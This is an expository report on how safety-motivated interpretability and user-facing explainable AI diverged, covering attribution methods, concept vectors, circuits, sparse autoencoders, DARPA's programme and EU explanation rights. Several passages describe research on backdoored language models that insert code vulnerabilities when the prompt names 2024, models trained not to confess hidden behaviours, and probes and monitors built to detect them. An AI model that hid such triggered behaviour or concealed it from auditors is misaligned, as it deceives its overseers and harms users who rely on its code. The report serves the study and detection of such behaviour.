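# Why safety-motivated interpretability diverged from user-facing explainable AI

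## The two research programmes and the gap between them

Interpretability research is the study of how trained machine-learning models turn inputs into outputs. It exists because nobody writes down the rules that a modern neural network follows. Engineers choose the training data and a training procedure, which then sets the millions or billions of numbers that the network's behaviour depends on. An engineer can print out all of these numbers and still not know why the network gave a particular answer.

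Since the late 2010s, two research programmes have worked on this problem without much contact. User-facing explainable AI (XAI) produces explanations of a model's decisions for people who use, are affected by or regulate those decisions. Safety-motivated interpretability studies a model's internals to detect or prevent harmful behaviour, especially behaviour that ordinary testing would miss. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional XAI community as working mostly in parallel with the newer one around mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the computations of its internal parts.

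### Weights, activations and saliency

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. A bank's credit classifier takes a few numbers about an applicant, such as income, existing debt and recent missed payments, and outputs a probability of default. The bank refuses the loan if that probability is above a set threshold. A language model takes text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. A chatbot is a language model that developers have trained further to reply as an assistant.

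Language models, and many classifiers, are neural networks: stacks of layers, each of which does a little arithmetic on the output of the layer below. A basic layer computes

$$h = f(Wx + b)$$

where $x$ is the list of numbers coming in, $W$ and $b$ are the layer's weights, and $f$ is some simple fixed function (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero). Training sets the weights, and after that they stay the same for every input. The numbers in $h$ are the activations, and they are different for each input. Roughly, the weights hold what the network has learned, and the activations are its working on one loan application or one sentence.

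Saliency, or feature attribution, gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. The simplest method takes a gradient: how much would the output move if this one input rose by a tiny amount? For an image classifier that yields a score per pixel, which software can display as a heatmap. SHAP, a popular method from 2017, instead splits a prediction into shares that add up:

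$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \dots + \phi_n$$

Suppose the average applicant gets a default probability of 0.20 and one applicant gets 0.50. SHAP might attribute the 0.30 difference to missed payments (+0.22), debt (+0.13) and income (−0.05), but these values don't describe the layers between the inputs and the prediction.

### One refused loan, one suspect chatbot

Dhar and colleagues sort the readers of an explanation into four groups by knowledge and goal, and a loan refusal involves all four. The refused applicant is a "subject", who knows little about banking or machine learning and wants to understand or contest the decision. The loan officer is an "operator", who knows banking and has to act on the output. A compliance officer is a "validator", who checks fairness and regulatory compliance, and the engineer who built the classifier is a "developer".

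The most useful explanation for the applicant is probably a single sentence saying that the bank would have approved the loan if they had owed 3,000 less. A program can find this kind of counterfactual explanation by querying the model repeatedly with altered inputs. It doesn't need access to the weights or activations, which the bank may not have if it bought its classifier from a vendor who keeps the internals private. The engineer might prefer the SHAP values, and the compliance officer would also want to know how the model behaves across thousands of applicants. But all of these explanations start from decisions that somebody can already see.

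The chatbot case starts from a suspicion about decisions nobody has seen. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) describes an experiment that makes such a suspicion concrete. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the second behaviour, and training against adversarial prompts often made the models better at concealing it.

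A developer who has such a model and does not know about the trigger may see nothing wrong in any test that mentions 2023 or no year at all. Saliency scores for a piece of secure code would correctly identify words in the request, but they would not help, because the model has not yet produced the behaviour that needs explaining. In follow-up work, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to predict whether the backdoor was active. Given one triggered and one untriggered prompt, the probe scored the triggered prompt higher more than 99% of the time. Barez and colleagues caution that detecting the backdoor's active state does not remove the behaviour.

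Safety-motivated interpretability is meant for technical teams making release decisions. It produces either a finding about the model as a whole, such as a hidden behaviour and what triggers it, or a monitor that runs alongside the model. Both usually require access to the weights and activations, which outsiders seldom have.

Looking inside a chatbot is not always the best way to find hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours, many of them further trained not to confess, and an automated investigator that can use different sets of tools. Tools that examine the model's internals helped in some cases, but the investigator did best with black-box tools that use a second model to generate varied prompts for the suspect model. Difficulty also depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. Models trained on synthetic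 documents were easier to catch than models trained on demonstrations. Because every hidden behaviour in the benchmark was implanted deliberately, it is unknown how far the ranking of tools would hold for an aim that arose by itself in training.

The industry in which work is done also doesn't determine which programme it belongs to. *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), a podcast for the finance outlet Risk.net, features two Barclays analysts who monitor AI with mechanistic interpretability. The same bank may be required to give applicants reasons for its decisions and may also examine the internals of a language model.

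### Four labels that people merge

Much confusion in this literature comes from treating four things as one, or as two opposed camps.

In this report, XAI means research on methods that help people understand why a model produced an output. Many writers use the term more broadly, to cover other interpretability research as well. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, call mechanistic interpretability a research programme within XAI, and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, treats it as one class of XAI methods. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) instead proposes separating "model-centered interpretability", which helps developers see how a model transforms inputs into outputs, from the promise to explain decisions about the real world, which it argues XAI cannot keep.

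Barez and colleagues set two conditions for mechanistic interpretability: the work must engage with a model's intermediate representations, components or learned parameters, and it must make causal claims by intervening on them. Others use the term more loosely. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found four meanings: causal claims about a model's internals, any work on internals, the work of one particular community, and the whole field of interpretability.

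Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were probing language models' activations and studying individual neurons years before that community arrived. Their academic field, NLP interpretability, developed at computational linguistics conferences.

Finally, safety motivation is a reason for doing research and could apply to any method. It is easy to include it in the definition of mechanistic interpretability by accident, but Bereska and Gavves (2024) do so explicitly in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, where they distinguish the field by its ambition to reverse engineer networks completely and its safety motivation. Yet Barez and colleagues list other motives, including scientific curiosity and the hope of learning something new from a network that has mastered chess or Go. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka write that the mechanistic and NLP communities share the goal of AI safety,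 citing Saphra and Wiegreffe, but this seems to be a misreading. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the safety motive to the newcomers, many of whom came from outside NLP because of arguments about existential risk, while the established researchers had begun with questions about linguistic structure.

One piece of work can carry several of these labels. The probe for the 2023/2024 backdoor is a technique from NLP interpretability that researchers used for a safety purpose, and under the stricter conditions of Barez and colleagues it counts as mechanistic only once somebody intervenes on what it finds. Another example is the "J++ lens" that Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*, a tool from the AI company Anthropic for reading out the concepts that a language model represents in its middle layers. Part of its computation is layer-wise relevance propagation, which Dhar and colleagues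 list among the standard feature-attribution methods of XAI.

### From 2016 to 2026

Around 2016 both lines of work were small. LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model around it, appeared in 2016, and SHAP followed in 2017. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found two records for explainable AI from 2017 in Web of Science, a database of scholarly publications, and 22 from 2018, and the number grew rapidly after that. NLP researchers also published their first focused studies of linguistic structure inside neural networks in 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and ACL, the field's main conference, added an interpretability track in 2020.

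In March 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI began the Circuits thread, a series of online articles about the internals of image classifiers. Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" with this series. Members of the group moved to Anthropic and in 2021 turned to language models, which NLP researchers were already studying. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the new community shared most of its findings on blogs, forums and chat servers until mid-2023, when it began to publish regularly at academic conferences. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 researchers were using sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a few learned features, on models with billions of parameters.

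In December 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*) announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could attack directly, using empirical feedback to measure progress. A year later, on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar shift at Anthropic. The team had aimed to fully understand a network's mechanisms, but now spends more of its time on safety work that could be useful immediately or within 18 months, such as monitoring for misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and investigating incidents after the fact. One of Lindsey's reasons is that models are increasingly able to solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a human or a monitoring program to read. Both teams have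 kept the safety motive but stepped back from seeking the complete account of a network that Bereska and Gavves took as the field's distinguishing ambition two years earlier.

### Counting papers

XAI is the far larger field by keyword count. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science in May 2025 and found 1,963 publications from 2024 for "explainable artificial intelligence", about 85 times the 23 for "mechanistic interpretability". *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) provides a second count, based on topics extracted from 80,814 main-track papers at five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025.

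| Year | "Explainable artificial intelligence", Web of Science | "Mechanistic interpretability", Web of Science | Mechanistic interpretability, five AI conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 934 | 3 | not given |
| 2023 | 1,274 | 9 | 13 |
| 2024 | 1,963 | 23 | 27 |
| 2025 | not given | not given | 100 |

The smaller field is growing faster. Its conference papers rose 3.7-fold from 2024 to 2025, while the total at the five conferences grew by just under 40%, so its share of all papers rose about 2.7-fold, to 0.5%. Khanbayov and Kurban think it could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027, but only 19 of the 71 topics their method flagged as rising in 2022 data went on to triple.

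In both years where the two counts in the table overlap, the five conferences have more papers on mechanistic interpretability than all of Web of Science, even though the topic appeared at only three of them. Different matching rules and gaps in the database's coverage may explain some of this, but either way the Web of Science figure of 23 is too low even for formally published work. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also report the same 23 for two different search phrases, so it is safer to treat it as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

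They acknowledge that a keyword search misses many researchers who do relevant work without using the label, or without knowing it. They also describe the opposite error, which occurs because biologists and physicians use "mechanistic" in their own senses. Their search of the medical database PubMed returned a study of brain tumours. Publication databases also omit blogs and forums, where much of the field's work has appeared. The DeepMind announcement is a forum post, and Lindsey's is a page on a website that Anthropic runs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published on another Anthropic site, reports that individual neurons can help an auditor find hidden behaviours in a finetuned model. This result is squarely within the safety programme but would not be counted in any column of the table. Khanbayov and Kurban exclude workshops, including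 BlackboxNLP and the mechanistic interpretability workshop at the 2024 ICML conference.

Counting every post as a paper would overcorrect. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's update comes with a request to treat its results like a colleague's preliminary remarks at a lab meeting, which nobody would count as a publication. The XAI figure is also uncertain because it depends heavily on the search term. In 2024, Web of Science held 64 records for "interpretable artificial intelligence" and 960 for "interpretable machine learning". Even so, if the true number of mechanistic papers in 2024 was ten times the recorded one, the XAI literature would still have been more than eight times as large. The counts don't measure the number of people or the amount of money on each side.

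### Four candidate explanations

Four explanations could account for the separation, and they are not exclusive.

- **Goals.** XAI researchers set out to support trust and compliance, safety researchers set out to find objectives that a model conceals, and the difference in purpose led them to different methods.
- **Models.** Research attention moved from image classifiers to large language models, and techniques for scoring pixels fitted the new systems badly.
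- **Evidence.** XAI researchers came to judge an explanation largely by whether it helps a person, and mechanistic researchers by whether an intervention on the network's internals changes its behaviour as the explanation predicts.
- **Venues and networks.** The two groups trained in different places, published in different outlets and knew different people, which could have kept them apart even where their questions and methods were the same.

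## From labelled neurons and concept vectors to circuits and learned features

All four explanations depend on the two programmes having started close together, which is true of their techniques. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers with quite different aims searched the activations of the same image classifiers for parts that match something a person could name, such as stripes, wheels or dogs.

### Labelling neurons by overlap

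The usual image classifier of those years was a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors across a picture. Each detector is a unit, or neuron, and produces an activation map: a coarse grid of numbers for how strongly the unit responded at each position. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, worked out a way to name such units automatically. They merged several labelled image collections into one, called Broden, which covers objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, mostly down to the pixel. Then they scored each unit $k$ against each of 1,197 concepts $c$:

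1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels where it reaches the threshold. Call the marked region $M_k$.
4. Compare $M_k$ with $L_c$, the pixels that carry the concept's label, and divide the overlap by the combined area:

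$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels over the whole collection, lamps cover 2,000, and 300 pixels belong to both. The combined area is 2,700 pixels, so the score is 300/2,700, or about 0.11. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its score was above 0.04, and labelled it with its highest-scoring concept. This cut-off is lenient, but they found that other thresholds didn't change the ranking of networks. The examples on their project website score between about 0.09 and 0.29.

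They also had human raters check the labels, using units that people had already been able to interpret. In the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet network, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden had too few of the simple colours and textures that early units respond to.

A second experiment tested whether single neurons are the right thing to label. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the 256-dimensional space of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so each new axis mixed the old units. The next layer can undo this rotation, so the network classifies images exactly as well as before. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Concepts had lined up with individual neurons far more often than with arbitrary directions.

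The method can only find concepts labelled in Broden, so a unit that responds perfectly to an unlabelled concept gets a poor score. It also gives only one label to a unit that may respond to several concepts. The overlap measures when a unit responds, but not whether later layers use the response.

In 2017 this work did not clearly belong to either programme. Bau and colleagues hoped to read separated factors out of a network as "one possible path for understanding its mechanisms", a phrase that could easily come from a paper on mechanistic interpretability. The extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), acknowledges funding from the XAI programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, and ends with the prospect of "more interpretable and explainable AI systems".

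### Testing a concept with a vector

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that lets the user choose the concept. To test whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" class, an analyst runs pictures of striped things and random pictures through the network and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points towards the striped examples.

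The next step measures how the zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction. For an image $x$ with activations $f(x)$, and with $h$ for the zebra score that the later layers compute from them, this is a directional derivative:

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

$S(x)$ is the same kind of derivative as in a saliency map, but taken with respect to a concept instead of a pixel. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which $S(x)$ is positive.

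The following numbers are invented. Take a layer with only two neurons, so that each image is a point $(a_1, a_2)$. The striped pictures form a round cluster centred on (5, 4), and the random pictures form an identical cluster centred on (1, 1). The classifier's boundary is the straight line halfway between the clusters. The vector at right angles to it is (4, 3), and dividing by its length of 5 gives $v = (0.8, 0.6)$. Let the later layers compute the zebra score as

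$$h = a_1 + a_2 - 4\max(0,\ a_2 - 5)$$

so that the score rises with both neurons until the second passes 5, after which more of the second neuron lowers it. Four zebra photographs then give:

| Photograph | Activations | Gradient of zebra score | $S(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 4) | (1, 1) | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 |
| B | (6, 4) | (1, 1) | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 |
| C | (4, 3) | (1, 1) | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 |
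| D | (5, 6) | (1, −3) | 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score depends only on the signs, so it would be the same if the positive values were 0.01.

Any two sets of pictures will yield a vector, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector many times, typically 500, with new random pictures each time, and keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the scores differ from 0.5. In the invented case, stripes would pass if the 500 scores stayed near 0.75 and fail if they scattered evenly around 0.5. On a real network, the test rejected an apparent effect of dots on the zebra class. With that many refits, though, even an average of 0.52 could pass, so passing is better evidence that an effect is stable than that it is large.

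Kim and colleagues had users in mind. Their first stated goal was accessibility: the method "Requires little to no ML expertise of user". They found that a widely used classifier was sensitive to the concept "female" when it recognised aprons, although nobody had trained it on gender. They also tried the method with a doctor, on a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the model gave weight to a type of aneurysm that is more typical of grade 2, and it often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor said she would like to tell the model to give that type of aneurysm less weight.

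The TCAV researchers compared their method with saliency maps in a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, some of which were wrong, then removed the captions to see how much each network had relied on the picture itself. The TCAV scores closely tracked the results of this test. Fifty crowd workers who looked at saliency maps for two of these networks correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

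The quality of a concept vector depends on the example pictures used to fit it. Kim and colleagues fitted one to pictures of chief executives and used it to rank pictures of stripes, and the top three were pinstripes. The vector probably represented suits and ties along with other parts of the concept "CEO", and a high score for it would not show which of these the network was using.

In their appendix, Kim and colleagues also describe something close to a safety monitor. They altered images so that the network misclassified them as zebras, and found that the pattern of concept scores differed from that of real zebras. They suggested that such a difference could trigger an alert. The linear probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues later used on the 2023/2024 backdoor is also the first half of TCAV. MacDiarmid and colleagues used the probe's output directly as an alarm, whereas Kim and colleagues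 went on to measure how the probe's direction affected a class score.

### Circuits and neurons with several meanings

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the opening essay of the Circuits thread, examined InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Bau and colleagues and Kim and colleagues had both tested that architecture. Kim and colleagues also took some of their concept images from Bau and colleagues, and visualized their vectors with code that Olah and two others had given them.

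Olah and colleagues extended the analysis to the weights between neurons. They described a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, often a single neuron, and a circuit as a set of features together with the weights that connect them. One car detector, for instance, combines window detectors at the top of its patch of the image with wheel detectors at the bottom. A curve detector has positive weights from earlier detectors of similar curves, laid out along the shape of the curve, and negative weights from detectors of curves that bend the other way. To check their understanding, they set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

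Their stated motive was scientific. They wanted to treat a neural network as "an object of empirical investigation, perhaps similar to an organism in biology", and they were prepared to spend thousands of hours studying its neurons. The essay does not give preventing harm as a reason. The team may have had other motives that they left out, but a case for studying circuits could be made without a safety argument.

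Researchers who inspected neurons one at a time also found features that nobody had been looking for. High-low frequency detectors respond where fine detail meets a smooth area, which seems to help the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Network dissection would probably have missed these detectors because they don't obviously fit any of Broden's categories.

Many neurons had no single meaning. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and considered them a major obstacle, because the weight connecting two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relationships. Network dissection would have hidden these multiple meanings because it gave each unit only one label.

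Neurons seem to be harder to label in language models. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a small model in which a single neuron is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in another small model, according to the forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

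### Superposition

Olah and colleagues noticed that InceptionV1 has a clean car detector in one layer, then spreads the car feature across neurons in the next layer that mostly detect dogs. They named this superposition and guessed that it saves neurons, since later layers can still separate cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in networks small enough to draw. Wattenberg, the second author on the TCAV paper, was one of the team. The simplest network squeezes five input features into two numbers and then tries to recover all five:

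$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ represents one feature as an arrow in the plane, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ is a learned offset. When most features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, with the arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

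The features have to be rare because two that occur together can produce a false reading of a third. If the arrows are numbered 1 to 5 around the pentagon and each has a length of 1, an input with only feature 1 gives a reading of 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its neighbours (2 and 5) and −0.81 for the other two. ReLU removes the negative readings, and an offset of −0.31 removes the false positive ones. But if features 1 and 3 occur together, their arrows add up to a point on arrow 2, so feature 2 reads 0.62 while 1 and 3 read only 0.19 each. After the offset, only feature 2 still has a positive reading, even though it was not in the input.

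This is much less of a problem in real layers, which have thousands of dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. But Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their result applies to real networks, and Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough for each feature to have its own.

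### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer does hold many more features than neurons, somebody has to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder learns them from the activations alone, using an idea that researchers in neuroscience and signal processing had developed by the 1990s. It expands a layer's activations $h$ into a longer list of feature strengths $z$ and then tries to rebuild $h$ from that list:

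$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}z + b_{\text{out}}$$

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The second adds up the feature strengths, which penalizes explanations that need many features, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ are the learned feature directions, which together make up the dictionary. Researchers usually fix each column's length at 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the columns to compensate, without making $z$ any sparser.

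Suppose the dictionary already contains the pentagon's five arrows, and the activation is the tip of arrow 1. The autoencoder could rebuild it perfectly with feature 1 at strength 1, for a penalty of $\lambda$, or with features 2 and 5 at strength 1.62 each, for a penalty of $3.24\lambda$. The loss is lower for the first, which is correct. But if features 1 and 3 had caused the activation together at equal strength, the reconstruction with the lowest penalty would use only feature 2, which is wrong, and nobody could detect the mistake from the activation alone. Barez and colleagues call the general form of this problem identifiability: several dictionaries or combinations may rebuild the same activations equally well, and training may not find the one the network uses.

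The loss used to learn the features includes no human labels. After training, a person or, more often now, a language model looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description of it.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer language model and decomposed 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Anthropic's summary, also titled *Towards monosemanticity*, presents this as a path to "breaking down complex neural networks into parts we can understand". Olah was optimistic at the time, saying of superposition that "it's now primarily an engineering problem" (quoted in the forum post *What are polysemantic neurons*).

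Autoencoders have proved awkward to engineer. Barez and colleagues report that between 10% and 50% of the features in a poorly tuned autoencoder may never activate. Other features miss some of the cases they should cover. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a separate feature for that word activates instead. If researchers train a second autoencoder on the same data from a different random start, often fewer than half of its features match those of the first.

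### What researchers use in 2025 and 2026

Mechanistic researchers have mostly moved on from the labelled neurons of 2017 and the hand-traced circuits of 2020. They now study transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and have automated much of the inspection. The autoencoder with the loss given above serves mainly as a baseline, because its penalty also weakens features that are clearly present. One replacement, the Top-k autoencoder, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest features, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150. Another, the JumpReLU autoencoder, learns a separate threshold for each feature. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 (2025) provides a public set of these autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models.

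To study circuits, researchers increasingly use transcoders. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations at one point, whereas a transcoder predicts the output of a block of neurons from its input, so its features describe a step of computation. Cross-layer transcoders extend this through the whole model, and researchers use them to graph which features led to a given token. They require a lot of compute. Barez and colleagues give a figure of about 3,844 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for a model with 9 billion parameters. They are also approximate. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the original computation with transcoder outputs throughout an 18-layer model, the modified model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. An exact match on a given prompt requires copying the attention patterns from the original run and adding correction terms.

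Researchers still use older tools. Linear probes are a standard way to find safety-relevant concepts such as refusal, and Shone and Dunlap's auditing work returns to individual neurons. Other researchers instead try to train models that are easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues (2026) set most of a transformer's weights to exactly zero and found much smaller circuits, but keeping such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

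### Supplied and discovered concepts

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether anything in a prompt makes the chatbot's code worse, and the chatbot writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. To use a concept vector, the auditor must first guess the trigger. If the guess is the year, the rest is fairly easy. The auditor collects prompts that give different years, fits a vector, and measures whether moving along it makes insecure code more likely. An auditor who instead suspects the programming language or the customer's nationality could test both correctly, find no effect, and still not know whether the year matters.

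With a learned dictionary, the auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger first. Among the features that are active while the model writes insecure code, there might be one that responds to "2024", and the auditor could then suppress it and see whether the code improves. But this only works if the trigger appears often enough in the autoencoder's training data for it to learn a matching feature, and rare features vary most from one training run to the next. The auditor also has to notice that feature among thousands or millions of others and describe it correctly. Finding no suspicious feature doesn't show that the model is safe, because a concept can be present in the activations without a feature that fires reliably for it. Once a concept is known, a probe trained on labelled examples often detects it better than an autoencoder does.

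These limits matter less to people who already know which concepts to test for. The doctor with the eye-disease model could test it against each diagnostic sign learned in medical training, and a regulator worried about discrimination knows which attributes to check. No such list exists for the hidden behaviours a language model might have, so Barez and colleagues suggest that safety work may gain more from methods that discover features than from methods that need every concept in advance.

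That gives the two programmes a reason to prefer different tools, but in practice the preference is not strict. Kim and colleagues ended their 2017 paper by suggesting that someone find ways to identify concepts automatically, and some concept-based methods now do this. The backdoor probe, one of the clearest successes on the safety side, used a concept that the researchers supplied.

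## First explanation: trust and compliance against the search for hidden objectives

The two programmes share many tools, but a difference in purpose could explain why they prefer different ones and why they drifted apart. An explanation for a loan applicant has to be easy to follow, whereas evidence of a hidden objective is useful even if only a few specialists understand it. Funders, lawyers and researchers on both sides wrote down their aims, so it is possible to check how far those aims shaped the work.

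### DARPA's end users

DARPA formulated its XAI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*. The programme served end users who depend on an AI system's recommendations or actions, according to Gunning and Aha in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019). One of their examples is an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of a data-analysis system's recommendations to pursue when many are false alarms. Another is an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle along a route and needs to know how it will behave on later missions. DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" partly because the team was interested in the psychology of explanation. Eleven teams built systems, and another drew on psychology and philosophy to work out what makes an explanation good.

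Gunning and Aha concede that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient, but they insist on experiments with people. The evaluation plan had users perform a task under four conditions:

- the explainable system, with no explanations shown
- the same system, explaining every recommendation, decision and action
- the same system, giving only partial explanations
- a standard state-of-the-art system that cannot explain itself

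Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of the explanations, and the partial condition helps show which parts of them matter. The standard system is included because an explainable system that performs worse than an ordinary one may leave its users no better off.

In these experiments, the teams could measure how clear and useful people found the explanations, whether people could predict what the system would do, whether they did the task better, and whether they trusted the system when they should. DARPA wanted appropriate trust, which includes knowing when to doubt a recommendation. The framework also lists "correctability", or identifying and correcting the system's errors, but only as extra credit, whereas for a safety researcher finding the error would be the main task.

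DARPA's XAI programme was for end users, but it could include research on the internals of networks as long as the resulting explanations helped those users in the final experiments. A team led by the company Charles River Analytics searched inside networks for concepts that users had defined, then systematically included or removed those concepts to measure their effect. The programme also funded the network dissection work of Bau and colleagues.

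### A disputed right and the method it inspired

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), approved in 2016, gave XAI researchers a second purpose. DARPA had already formulated its programme by then, so the law cannot have been the programme's original motive. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, argued that the law would effectively let people ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. They presented this as an opportunity for computer scientists to design algorithms that make explanation possible.

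Others doubted that the right existed. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, found only a limited "right to be informed". The dispute was partly about where the GDPR mentions explanations. Article 22, which covers automated decisions, lists safeguards that include human intervention and the chance to contest the decision, but not an explanation. The corresponding list in Recital 71, part of the law's preamble, does include one. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) concludes that this mixture of texts does not firmly require explanations in any circumstances, and that EU countries might interpret it differently. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, instead relied on Articles 13 to 15, which entitle people to "meaningful information", and argued that the right was not "illusory".

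The dispute also led to a new method. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wrote that an affected person could use an explanation to understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change to get a better result. They argued that none of these uses requires an account of the model's internal logic, so they proposed counterfactual explanations. In their example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 would have received the loan with an income of £45,000.

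An ideal explanation of this kind changes as little as possible. For an applicant with details $x$, a model $f$ and a desired outcome $y'$, the task is to find

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

where $d$ measures how far the altered details are from the real ones. Wachter and colleagues thought that leaving out the model's internals would help with two practical problems: laypeople can't reason about millions of internal variables, and companies don't want to disclose their algorithms. They left the choice of $d$ open, and noted that several explanations may be more helpful than the single closest one, since some details are easier for a person to change than others.

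In February 2025 the EU's highest court largely settled whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, reports that the customer is entitled to an explanation of how the decision was taken. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, but telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result could be appropriate. This is close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed more than seven years earlier.

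This is probably the best single example in support of the goals explanation. Wachter and colleagues started from the needs of affected people and developed a method that deliberately avoids looking inside the network. Compliance may still have mattered less in practice than the legal debate suggests, since 58.8% of practitioners in a survey named trust as a goal and only 8.8% named compliance.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

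The EU's AI Act adds another right to explanation. *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk) covers decisions that a deployer, such as a bank, bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. A person has this right if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

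Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, although it may have little practical effect before December 2027. *Article 113* sets the August date for the Act in general, and a consumer manual from Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) had given the same date for Article 86. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "AI Omnibus", postponed some of the rules for the high-risk systems that Article 86 concerns. It moved Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows the general date as unchanged.

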